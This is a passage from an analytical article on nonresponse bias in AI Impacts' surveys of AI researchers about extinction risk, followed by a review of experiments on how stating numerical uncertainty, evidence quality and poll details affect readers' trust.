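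Christiano's calculation is sound, but his estimate of k is a judgement. He said he knew of no literature that would help to estimate the effect, and he relied on a general sense of how large correlations are in other fields. The demographic benchmark is also open to question, because gender and career stage have no obvious connection to the survey's subject, while views about the risks of AI do, at least for people who guess what the survey will ask. This is a reason to allow for ratios somewhat above 1.5, but not for ratios close to 9.4.

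In reply, lilly cited a consensus that response rates below about 70% raise concerns about nonresponse bias, and said that many medical journals won't publish surveys below a threshold. According to lilly, JAMA asks for more than 60% and the BMJ for more than 65%. A threshold limits the worst-case error, but a survey that just clears 60% can still be wrong by up to 40 points in principle. It seems odd to treat a 61% response rate as safe and a 15% rate as worthless when the size of the opinion gap is unknown in both cases.

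Katja Grace asked lilly why they believed that many researchers are unconcerned, and why the basis for that belief was less biased than the survey. lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results did not match the level of concern among friends and colleagues. lilly recognised that this was weak evidence for anyone else. Two professors' circles of colleagues are also a self-selected sample, with no response rate. Christiano's impression of academic opinion was broadly consistent with the survey.

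The most useful part of the exchange may be lilly's suggestion for a different design. AI Impacts spent about $138,000 on payments to participants. lilly suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers instead and offering each of them $100. If 30% answered, the payments would come to $120,000. The 1,200 answers would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points, so the smaller sample would lose very little precision, and the higher response rate would shrink the range without assumptions from 85 points to 70. Grace replied that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything" it had lowered the response rate. lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. In AI Impacts' later FAQ on the survey's methodology, Grace lists a version of the idea among the things her team could still do, which is to pay some people much more than $50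 and measure the effect on the answers.

The two also disagreed about citation. lilly admitted citing such results and saw that this "may serve a useful rhetorical function", because few readers check references, but thought people shouldn't make a habit of it. Christiano said it was dishonest to cite work that one thinks provides no evidence. He himself thought the 15% response rate did not seriously undermine the main conclusions. He thought a bigger complication was that most respondents had not thought much about AI's long-term effects, so their answers were closer to intuitive reactions than expert assessments.

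### Deciding whether to open the survey

AI Impacts gives several arguments that k is close to 1 for its 2023 survey, each about a different point at which researchers could have dropped out.

Most people who didn't respond never saw a question. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and people who don't know that a survey asks about extinction can't choose to take it for that reason. The invitation also offered $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had chosen to attend an event about the risk they were asked about, so their much higher answers can't be used to estimate k for an email that didn't mention it.

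The disguise was incomplete, however. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that the emails contained links to earlier rounds and some of the organisers' names and affiliations, and that recognition was increasingly likely because the earlier surveys had received much public attention. In 2024, four respondents mentioned Grace by her first name in their written answers.

Grace checks whether recognition matters by looking at what happened when the organisers were less recognisable. In 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was also 5%. In 2022 she sent invitations with various combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI risk. All the combinations got similar response rates. She says this wasn't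 a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation and favouring the versions that seemed to work.

An experiment that varied the logo on survey invitations could miss self-selection if it compared only response rates. A logo that attracted concerned researchers and put off the same number of unconcerned ones would make the answers more alarming without changing the response rate. The experiment would need to compare the answers each version produced, and with small batches of invitations, only large differences would show up.

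### Leaving after seeing the questions

In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey, and 492 of them (15%) left without answering anything. They could see up to three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned human extinction. In the worst case, all 492 were unconcerned researchers who left because of what they saw. On the general version of the extinction question, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and counting a proportional share of the 492 as giving less than 10% would lower this to 40%. The real effect is probably much smaller, since people also close surveys because they are busy.

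Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. AI Impacts argues that this is also evidence about the people who never opened the survey. If many researchers disliked the extinction questions enough to avoid a survey that might contain them, some of those who came across the questions unprepared should have quit, and hardly anyone did. The argument has some force, but a person who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and expects $50 at the end has more reason to finish than someone reading an invitation has to start.

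*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that only 536 of the 738 respondents in 2022 (73%) finished the survey, so the 95% does not apply to that year. The widely quoted 48% is the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, and it comes from the 559 answers from 2022 that the paper uses to compare the two rounds. Its margin of error is therefore 4.1 points rather than 3.6. More importantly, it leaves out 179 people who began the survey. If none of them would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, the share among all 738 would be 36%, and if all of them would have, it would be 61%. Nothing suggests that either extreme is true, but the low dropout rate in a different year is not evidence that the 2022 figure is sound.

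### Comparing respondents with nonrespondents

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and looked up public information about them, including gender, region, citations, the year they started their PhD and whether they worked in industry. This is the only check that includes data on people who did not answer.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports in its abstract that most groups responded at similar rates, which is a generous summary. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

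But a difference in participation biases the results only if the groups also differ in opinion. Researchers in industry and academia gave the same median answer to the extinction questions, 5%, so the shortage of industry researchers seems to have had little effect on the median. Citations also made little difference. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48%, for people who had spent 20 years or more in their field, but the sample included few of them, and the median was five years. The regional bias runs in the opposite direction from the one critics suspect. Respondents who were undergraduates in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so more answers from Asia would have raised the average level of concern.

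The shortage of women among respondents matters little. If women were 6.6% of respondents and 10% of nonrespondents, and the share of women giving at least a 10% chance was 20 points lower than the share of men, the bias formula implies that the overall figure would be too high by 0.85 × 3.4% × 20 points, or about 0.6 points.

One forum commenter suggested weighting the answers so that the sample matches the invited researchers on such traits. This would correct the small errors just described. Because the survey only records the opinions of people who responded, weighting would not correct for a difference in opinion between two men of the same age at the same university, one of whom answered the email while the other deleted it.

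### Researchers who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts' strongest argument relies on a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top option, "a great deal", which described the subject as a particular interest. People whose work is to reduce extinction risk would almost certainly have chosen it, so they can't have been more than about a tenth of the respondents. If everyone who chose that option also gave at least a 10% chance on the general extinction question, removing them would lower the share who did from 47% to 41%. That drop overstates the effect of self-selection, since any fair sample of AI researchers would include some such people.

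AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. These people are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey out of concern about extinction. Their median answer was 5%, the same as the whole sample's.

A minority of strongly motivated people did not produce the median. Mild self-selection across the whole sample is harder to rule out, because someone with no settled views may still be slightly more inclined to click on a link about the future of AI if the subject makes them uneasy. The 5% median among people who had thought little about the subject also comes only from those who responded.

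The median is a crude measure of the effect of self-selection anyway, because so many people give round numbers. On the 2023 question about extremely bad outcomes, about 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, about 20% gave 5% or slightly more, and 38% gave 10% or more. The median is 5% as long as the middle person falls in the second group. If researchers who gave at least 5% were 1.3 times as likely to answer as those who gave less, the true median would still be 5%, although the true share giving at least 10% would be about 34% instead of 38%. The true median would drop below 5% at a ratio just under 1.4, which is smaller than the ratio Christiano took from the demographic data. The claim that half of AI researchers give at least a 5% chance is therefore less robust than AI Impacts suggests, while the claim that a large minority give at least a 10% chance would hold at much larger ratios.

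The published results leave it unclear how closely interest in the subject is linked to concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports in one table that 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. If that were right, any tendency for interested researchers to answer more often would inflate the results considerably. But the next table gives a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group gave more than 10%. The 71% and 34% also imply that about 1,000 people in the two groups gave more than 10%. Only about 1,030 respondents in the whole survey gave 10% or more, so just 30 or so of the roughly 970 remaining respondents, or 3%, could have done so. At least one table must contain a mistake, so it would be unwise to cite the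 71% without checking it against the survey's public data. On the separate extinction questions the gap was modest, with medians of 9% and 5%.

### Researchers who refused because of their views

Some people do decline because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine learning researcher, declined to take part in the ESPAI because he objected to the perspective behind its questions. He must have known roughly what the questions were, so the vague invitation did not conceal the survey's content from everyone. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part in an earlier survey of experts.

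Two well-known refusals are weak evidence of how common such refusals are. Of the 12 people who used AI Impacts' link in 2024 to explain why they were declining, two gave opinion-related reasons. Their objections were to advocacy for slowing AI progress and to "long-term" risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". People with these worries probably give lower estimates of extinction risk than the average respondent, so their absence would make the results look more alarming.

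Grace says this tiny poll suggests that something like 10% of nonrespondents might decline for such reasons, though she thinks it unlikely. If 10% of nonrespondents in 2024 refused because of their views, they were 9% of everyone invited. If none of them would have given at least a 10% chance, and all other nonrespondents resemble the respondents, the true share is 0.91 × 51%, or 46%, which corresponds to a selection ratio of 1.2. Taking two out of twelve (17%) at face value gives a true share of 43% and a ratio of about 1.4.

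Twelve people are too few to support either number. Even if they were a random sample of the nonrespondents, a 95% interval for the proportion who refused because of their views would run from about 2% to 48%. At 48%, the true share would be 29% and the ratio about 2.6. But the 12 are not a random sample, because people with a complaint are more likely to click on a link that asks for one, which suggests the real proportion is lower. Grace notes that people who say they don't have time may also be influenced by their views, because they might have found the time if they had been more worried.

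Another survey of a similar population hints that results can vary by more than the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with AI Impacts' 5%. It drew on authors at the same two venues as the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI and had a response rate of 20% (524 out of 2,652). Differences in timing, in the rest of the questionnaire or in who chose to answer could all explain the gap. A small difference in response rates could not explain it alone, since it barely changes the first factor in the bias formula.

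### Did falling participation raise the median?

Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the response rate fell from 13.8% to 10.3% of all addresses, while the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. Christiano argued that nonresponse distorts comparisons over time less than it distorts the level in any one year. This holds as long as the selection ratio stays about the same, but a sudden fall in participation is a reason to wonder whether it did.

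In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general version gave at least a 10% chance, about three points short of the 50% needed for a median of 10%. Combining all three versions of the question, weighted by number of answers, gives about 46.5% for 2023, compared with 51% for 2024. The 4.5-point difference is somewhat more than chance would normally produce with samples of this size (the 95% margin for the difference is about 3.2 points), though the mix of versions may have differed between the two years.

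A fairly small change in who answered could account for the whole increase. In 2023, concerned respondents made up 6.4% of everyone invited and unconcerned respondents 7.4%. If nobody's opinion changed, these figures would have to fall to about 5.3% and 5.0% to give 51% in 2024. Participation would then have dropped by 18% among concerned researchers and by 32% among unconcerned ones, raising the selection ratio by a factor of 1.2. That could easily happen if, for example, some unconcerned researchers had learned to recognise the survey after a year of publicity and ignored it. Removing mistakenly invited people in 2024 might also have changed the mix.

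Other results count against this explanation. Participation also fell slightly between 2022 and 2023, from 17% to 15%, but the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell too, from 48% to 38%. And if the 2024 sample simply contained more worried people, concern about other things should probably have risen as well, but it did not. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information using AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought so about the manipulation of public opinion. Both figures were slightly lower in 2024. Concern about AI helping dangerous groups or authoritarian rulers did not rise either.

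This makes a general increase in anxious respondents unlikely, although the change in selection could have been specific to views about extinction. A real change of opinion is at least as plausible. The researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved five years closer between the two rounds, and 14 months of rapid progress in AI gave them reasons to revise both estimates. The aggregate results can't separate the two explanations. Comparing the answers of people who took part in both rounds would help, because a change in who responded couldn't explain a shift in their answers.

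## What stating numerical uncertainty does to trust

Writers who leave out an error range or a response rate often expect that including it would lower readers' trust in the figure or in the people who produced it. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with a total of 5,780 participants, published in 2020. The results apply only indirectly to caveats about AI surveys, because participants read ranges or short statements of uncertainty about figures such as the unemployment rate, and none read about a response rate.

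### The five experiments

In the first experiment, 1,122 people from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, read a short text about the number of unemployed people in the UK, the number of tigers left in India, or the rise in global temperature since 1880. One group read only an estimate, such as "an estimated 1,484,000" unemployed people. A second group also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Instead of a range, a third group read that "there is some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

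Participants then rated how uncertain the number was (the average of a 7-point and a 10-point scale). They also rated, on 7-point scales, how reliable and trustworthy the number was and how trustworthy the report's writers were. Perceived uncertainty rose from 4.14 with the number alone to 4.78 with the range and 5.82 with the verbal statement. Trust in the number was 4.52 with the number alone, 4.31 with the range, a difference that could be due to chance, and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Trust in the writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively. The topic made no meaningful difference.

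The second experiment (877 people) used only the unemployment figure and varied the size of the uncertainty. Some participants saw a range half as wide as the original, others one twice as wide, and the verbal statement became "slightly higher or lower" or "a lot higher or lower". This had surprisingly little effect. The widest range was four times the narrowest, yet size made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Trust in the number and in the source was slightly higher with the smallest uncertainty than with the original, but the largest did not differ significantly from either. The verbal statement again lowered trust in the number, though this time not in the source. (Anyone checking the paper should know that its results section swaps the labels of the 68% and 99.99% intervals. The methods section has them right.)

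For the third experiment, 1,200 people read a short news article about a fall in UK unemployment of 116,000. One version gave no uncertainty, and the other seven expressed it as follows:

| Format | Wording | Trust in the number, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Range with estimate | "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" | No significant change |
| Range alone | "between 17,000 and 215,000" | Lower |
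| Plus or minus | "116,000 (±99,000)" | Lower |
| Explicit statement | "there is some uncertainty around this figure: It could be somewhat higher or lower" | Lower |
| Implicit statement | "there is a range around this figure: could be somewhat higher or lower" | No significant change |
| Single word | "an estimated 116,000" | No significant change |
| Word and number | "an estimated 116,000 (±99,000)" | Lower |

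The four formats that lowered trust each did so by about half a point on the 7-point scale. "±99,000" lowered trust about as much as the explicit statement, although it contains the same information as the range with an estimate, which had almost no effect. This matters for surveys because pollsters usually report a margin of error as "plus or minus". The word "estimated" did not make the figure seem more uncertain, so using it does not communicate a caveat. No format changed trust in the civil servants responsible for the figures, compared with the version without uncertainty.

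Unemployment is not very controversial, so the fourth experiment used immigration. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 1,050 people who matched the UK population on age, gender and region. The article said that 101,000 more people came to the UK from the EU in 2017 than left. Its other versions gave "(range between 68,000 and 132,000)", "(±33,000)", "around 101,000", or the statement that "there is uncertainty around the exact figure—it could be higher or lower". Both numerical formats raised perceived uncertainty, from 4.47 to about 5.25, without significantly lowering trust in the number. The explicit statement raised it to 5.52 and lowered trust in the number from 3.90 to 3.28. Trust in the civil servants did not change.

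The last experiment used a real article on the BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Readers saw that unemployment "rose to 3.9%", "rose to an estimated 3.9%" or "rose to an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". A link after the first paragraph invited them to take a survey. The range raised perceived uncertainty slightly, from 3.31 to 3.56 on a 7-point scale, and had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

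The BBC field experiment gave the most realistic result of the five, but it didn't test an explicit verbal statement of uncertainty, the format that reduced trust most in the other experiments. The 1,531 people analysed had also chosen to click on the link. They were 74% men, about three-quarters had a degree, and they already trusted the statisticians (5.28 out of 7 on average). Readers who distrust official statistics may have reacted differently or not clicked at all.

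### Pooled effects and the international study

Van der Bles and colleagues combined the first four experiments' results for the two formats that appeared in all of them, the range with an estimate and the explicit verbal statement. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers). The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15, and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55.

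If answers follow a bell curve, a random reader who saw the range will trust the number less than a random reader who saw no uncertainty about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range had no effect. For a reader who saw the verbal statement, the figure is about 65%. On a 7-point scale, trust falls by roughly 0.2 points with the range and 0.7 points with the verbal statement.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to other countries. Its first study was much larger, surveying 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. All participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. One group also read "(range between 10% and 34%)", and another read "there is some uncertainty about that percentage, it could be somewhat higher or lower".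 The work is sometimes cited from the 2021 preprint by Kerr and colleagues, subtitled "an international study", but the journal version, published in Royal Society Open Science in November 2023, is the one to cite.

The table compares the two sets of results in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Range, van der Bles and colleagues | Verbal statement, van der Bles and colleagues | Range, Kerr and colleagues | Verbal statement, Kerr and colleagues |
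|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.09 |

The −0.04 is converted from the raw difference of 0.06 points. The 2020 paper prints an interval of −0.03 to 0.06 beside the −0.03, which must contain a misprint because its lower bound equals the estimate.

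In both studies, verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more than numerical ranges did, and trust in the number fell more than trust in its source. But the verbal statement had much smaller effects in the international study, so the 0.55 should not be treated as a constant. The effects on trust in the number varied little between countries, except in South Korea, where the range reduced that trust more.

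In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in the UK a figure for daily COVID-19 deaths. The figure was either the average over the past week (555, with a range of 439 to 698) or a forecast for the coming week (591, with a range of 371 to 1,081). Stating the uncertainty in words lowered trust in the number by 0.25 standard deviations, but giving the range did not lower it. Neither affected trust in the source, and people trusted the forecast as much as the past average. However, the range did not make the number seem more uncertain either, which may explain why it did not lower trust. Among people who read about the past week, perceived uncertainty was 3.70 with the range and 3.72 without it.

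### What "costs little trust" means

People who have just read one number with a range rate its source about as trustworthy as people who read the number alone. Trust in the number itself falls slightly. The drop was 0.15 points in the international study, and it took more than 10,000 participants to establish. The third and fourth experiments could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, so a null result in either does not rule out a smaller loss of trust.

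Stating uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in the number or the source in any of these studies. Opposing reactions could in principle cancel out and produce an average effect of zero. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* points out that admitting uncertainty may make a source seem more honest but, at least to some people, less competent. If so, a single question about trust could miss both effects. The BBC experiment included a separate question about competence and found no effect on it, but participants gave very similar answers to the trust and competence questions.

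A small loss of trust may also not be the right amount. In the third experiment, the range ran from almost no fall in unemployment to nearly twice the headline figure, yet trust in the number dropped by only 0.10 points out of 7. That will please a writer who wants to keep readers persuaded, but one who wants them to be as confident as the evidence warrants should ask whether they understood the range, particularly since quadrupling its width in the second experiment hardly affected readers.

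Finally, trust differs from persuasion. The researchers asked whether readers found the figures and their sources trustworthy, but did not report whether a range changed anyone's mind about immigration or the economy. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that across 43 articles, technical uncertainty, usually numerical uncertainty such as a margin of error, had no effect on credibility but slightly weakened attitudes (d = −0.15). A range might therefore make a message slightly less convincing without making its source less credible.

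### Whether prior beliefs change the effect

Before showing the migration article, van der Bles and colleagues asked participants whether immigration was good for the economy, for cultural life and for the country as a place to live. People with positive attitudes trusted the number and its source more than other participants did, but both groups reacted in much the same way to the statement of uncertainty. The result was the same in an analysis that used the full attitude scale.

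This may be because the text did not clearly favour one side. It described the figure as the lowest since 2013 but also said EU migrants were still adding to the population, so readers on both sides could find something to agree with. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that the messages were not controversial enough, even though the topics were.

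Their own design avoided this problem. In their first study, 600 people in the United States rated how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. They then read that the mRNA vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, with or without a verbal statement of uncertainty. A second study, with 1,001 people, used changes in extreme weather. The statement of uncertainty lowered people's trust in the information and its source when the evidence agreed with what they already believed, and raised it when the evidence contradicted their beliefs. This happened on both sides of each issue.

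That result is more relevant to a survey about AI catastrophe than the null result on immigration. The topic divides people, and the survey figure favours one side. The statements in these experiments were also verbal and gave a reason for the uncertainty, as a sampling caveat does. If the pattern holds, a reader who already fears AI will trust the survey figure less after reading the caveat, and a sceptic will trust it more. An advocate who tests a caveat only on supporters would then overestimate how much it reduces trust overall. Dries and colleagues found no sign that the statements polarised people's trust or beliefs.

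### The wider literature

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 28 experimental studies, provides the broadest evidence about trust in the source. It found no overall effect on that trust, both across all the studies, 23 of which had null results, and among the seven without major methodological problems. This agrees with the small and often undetectable effects on trust in sources in the experiments above. It doesn't contradict the larger effect of verbal statements on trust in the number, because the review did not cover that effect.

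One problem the reviewers identified is that many control texts already contained some uncertainty. Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), an article in a Polish online magazine about the media, reports that this was true of 18 of the 28 experiments and that 27 used fictitious messages. In the first of the 2020 experiments, even the control group read about "an estimated" number of unemployed people, and the control text in the COVID-19 study said "about 17%". The control text about migration contained no such word, and the pattern there was similar, so uncertainty in the control texts probably does not explain the results.

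Reporterzy.info also reports that numbers calm readers, but the review itself found no moderating effects in an exploratory subgroup analysis. The evidence for preferring numbers to words comes mainly from individual experiments that compared them directly, and these mostly show a difference in how much readers trust the number.

Some studies do find that stating uncertainty lowers trust in sources. Kerr and colleagues cite one by Kreps and Kriner in which people who read a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less general trust in scientists than people who read a single number. Open disagreement seems to put trust at greater risk than uncertainty on which experts agree. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues report that credibility tends to fall when readers learn of uncertainty through a conflict between experts. So readers may respond differently to "the organisers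 say that 15% responded" than to "critics say the survey is unreliable", even if both refer to the same response rate.

### How AI Impacts summarised the experiments

AI Impacts, which organises the ESPAI, says in its summary of the 2020 paper that stating uncertainty numerically "is fine", because people become less confident in the number but do not lose trust in the source. This matches the pooled effects of −0.15 and −0.03 if "numerically" means a range with an estimate. It doesn't fit the results for the "plus or minus" format in the third experiment, which the pooled figures leave out.

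The summary is less accurate about verbal statements. It first correctly describes the loss of trust in the source as small, but later says that such statements cause people "to distrust the source". In the first experiment, average trust in the source fell from 4.55 to 4.19, still above the middle of the scale. The other three experiments in the pooled analysis found no significant loss.

AI Impacts also writes that when people receive numerical uncertainty, "they respond the way they should". It is sensible for trust to fall, but the experiments had no standard for how far it should fall, and readers' indifference to the width of the range counts against the claim. The suggestion that verbal statements make people overestimate the uncertainty has the same problem. Readers perceived more uncertainty with words than with a range, but the experiments don't show which group was closer to the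 truth.

Smaller details in the summary also need checking. It lists the first three surveys as taking two minutes, but the paper gives about 12 minutes for those and two minutes only for the BBC survey. The summary also has trust in the numbers varying with political ideology, but the analysis of the migration article used attitudes to immigration.

The Nuffield Foundation, which funded the research, gave its press release a more careful headline, *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*. Trust in journalists did not change in any of the three experiments that measured it. Trust in the migration article itself was 0.38 points lower with the explicit verbal statement of uncertainty, a difference just short of statistical significance.

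### Applying the results to AI surveys

A margin of error is the caveat closest to what the experiments tested. In the 2022 ESPAI, 48% of the 559 people whose answers AI Impacts used gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A writer could report this as "48% (range between 44% and 52%)". The share of researchers who hold an opinion is a present fact, like the number of unemployed people, so there is little reason to expect this range to reduce trust in the source, although it doesn't account for nonresponse bias.

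If the writer instead says that 17% of those invited answered, that number doesn't give a range around the 48%, and neither does "it could be somewhat higher or lower". Stating the response rate may therefore lower trust in the 48% about as much as the verbal statement did.

The comparison is uncertain, though, because a response rate also gives a specific reason for doubt. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment on UK GDP in which a caveat explaining that later information would probably lead to revisions had no effect on trust in the source.

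A response rate also gives readers a reason to doubt the evidence itself, so it is a form of indirect uncertainty. Both research teams say they studied direct uncertainty, and Kerr and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds. Experiments on evidence quality and poll methods are more relevant here.

Turning a sampling caveat into a range brings it closer to the tested format. For the 51% in the 2024 ESPAI, selection ratios between 0.67 and 1.5 give a true share of 41% to 61%. The second experiment suggests that readers might trust this range about as much as the much narrower margin of error, so giving the more honest range may lose little additional trust. But its limits come from a judgement about who tends to answer surveys, and no one has shown that readers treat such a range like one from a national statistics office.

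Participants in the 2020 experiments rated civil servants, statisticians and the writers of an official report. A reader of an AI survey also has different sources to judge: the researchers who answered, the organisers and whoever is quoting the result, who may be campaigning. A caveat might damage trust in the organisers without changing trust in the researchers, and a single question about "the source" would not detect this.

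The forecast of COVID-19 deaths is some evidence that people do not react differently to uncertainty about the future, but it was for only one week ahead, came from epidemiological models, and could soon be checked against the actual count. An expert's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI, by contrast, is a personal judgement about an event with no precedent. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future than with uncertainty about measurable facts, and that more emotional topics could produce stronger reactions.

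The results that plausibly apply to surveys of AI experts are fairly modest. A writer can add a range to a survey percentage without much risk to the source's reputation, and should put the range beside the estimate instead of using "plus or minus". Readers are unlikely to take words such as "estimated" as a warning. A vague statement that the results may not be representative will probably lower trust in the figure more than a range would, without showing readers how much less to trust it.

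## How readers respond to news that a sample is weak

Psychologists have studied how people react to information about the quality of evidence by attaching quality labels to health statistics, and survey researchers have done so by describing opinion polls that used better or worse methods. None of the experiments below used a survey of AI researchers, so applying their results to one means reasoning from subjects such as COVID-19, commuter taxes and gun control.

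### Labels for low-quality evidence

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised trials in the United States. The trials used an infographic, adapted from one in The Lancet, that put the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission at 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it.

In the first trial, 949 people saw the infographic with a label that rated the evidence as high or low, then answered questions on 7-point scales. Trust in the information averaged 4.74 with the high label and 4.11 with the low one. The low label also made eye protection seem less effective (4.16 against 4.64) and made people less inclined to wear it in busy public places (3.47 against 3.85). Half the participants read about the "certainty" of the evidence instead of its "quality", which made no difference to these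 ratings.

The second trial (1,191 people) added a group that saw no label, which is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to include a caveat:

| Average rating out of 7 | Low quality | No label | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear it | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

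Compared with no label, the low label reduced trust by 0.25 standard deviations and perceived effectiveness by 0.19, but it had no significant effect on intentions. The paper's abstract reports lower intentions, but that result comes from the first trial, which compared the low label with the high label. So neither trial shows that adding a low label to an unlabelled message makes people less willing to act.

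People seem to assume that a statistic is fairly sound unless they learn otherwise. Schneider and colleagues go slightly further, concluding that people who see no label respond as if the evidence were of high quality. But average trust without a label was about two-thirds of the way from the low group to the high group, and a trial of this size could easily miss a modest difference between "high" and "no label".

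The original Lancet infographic had given the evidence on eye protection a low rating. Participants who saw no label therefore trusted the evidence more than the experts' rating justified, and an accurate label lowered trust. If the same holds for surveys, leaving out a response rate can lead readers to trust a survey too much. A reader of Tegmark's article probably assumes that the survey behind it had no serious weakness.

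A response rate is harder to interpret than these labels, though, because readers have to judge for themselves whether it is low.

### Evidence of unknown quality

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to a sampling caveat in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*. In three UK studies with 6,489 participants, everyone read an estimate of how many people out of 100 who test positive for COVID-19 will die (eight, in the first study). Some then read about the quality of the evidence behind the estimate. They were either told that it was poor, with reasons, or that it was unknown.

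The table shows the effect of each statement, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone. "Use in decisions" combines how likely people were to base their own COVID-19 decisions on the figure with how much they thought the government should base its decisions on it.

| Statement about the quality of the evidence | Study | Trust in the figure | Use in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
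| Uncertain, because experts disagree | 1 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain, because data are lacking | 1 | −0.28 | −0.19 |
| Could be high or could be low | 2 | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| Could be high or could be low | 3 | −0.22 (not significant) | −0.29 |
| Low, with no reason | 3 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Low, because experts disagree | 3 | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Low, because data are lacking | 3 | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.21 (not significant) |

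Similar effects on trust were significant in the first study but not in the third, probably because the third had only about 300 people in each group, compared with more than 600 in the first. Statements that the evidence was good raised trust by 0.13 to 0.24, but only one of these four increases was significant.

Participants who read that the evidence could be either good or bad lost about as much trust as those who read that it was bad. This result is the most relevant to nonresponse, because the size and direction of nonresponse bias are usually unknown. A writer who says that the direction of the bias is unknown may get much the same reaction as one who calls the survey poor.

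Giving a reason made no detectable difference either. Readers may react to being told that the evidence is flawed and pay little attention to the particular flaw. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people might care more about the reason when the subject affects them personally.

The two sets of experiments had different results after trust fell. In the UK, people said they were less willing to use the figure in decisions, but asking about that is close to asking whether they trust the figure. In the second American trial, wearing eye protection was a separate choice that people could make for other reasons, and it hardly changed. By analogy, a caveat could make people rely less on an AI survey without changing which AI policies they support.

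### What makes a poll look credible

Stadtmüller, Silber and Beuthner (2022), in *What Influences Trust in Survey Results?*, tested whether the details that news reports give about polls affect readers' trust. Each of the 3,313 participants in Germany rated four descriptions of a fictitious survey on higher tax allowances for commuters. The researchers varied the survey's result, sponsor and number of respondents, and whether the description called the survey representative or mentioned random selection. They did not vary the response rate. Sample size and representativeness affected trust, but the details of the method mattered much less than the participants' own characteristics. More educated participants gave those details more weight.

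In *Trust in Survey Results. A Cross-country Replication Experiment*, Stefkovics and Kmetty (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,761 people in the United States and Hungary. Half of them rated the commuter survey, and the others rated one on whether immigration is good for the economy. The table shows how much each detail changed trust on a 7-point scale. Changes for sample size are measured against a survey of 100 people, and changes for the other two details are measured against a description that omits the detail.

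| Detail | Commuters, Hungary | Commuters, US | Immigration, Hungary | Immigration, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 respondents | +0.24 | +0.69 | +0.29 | +0.55 |
| 10,000 respondents | +0.40 | +1.17 | +0.44 | +0.97 |
| "Representative" | +0.09 | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |
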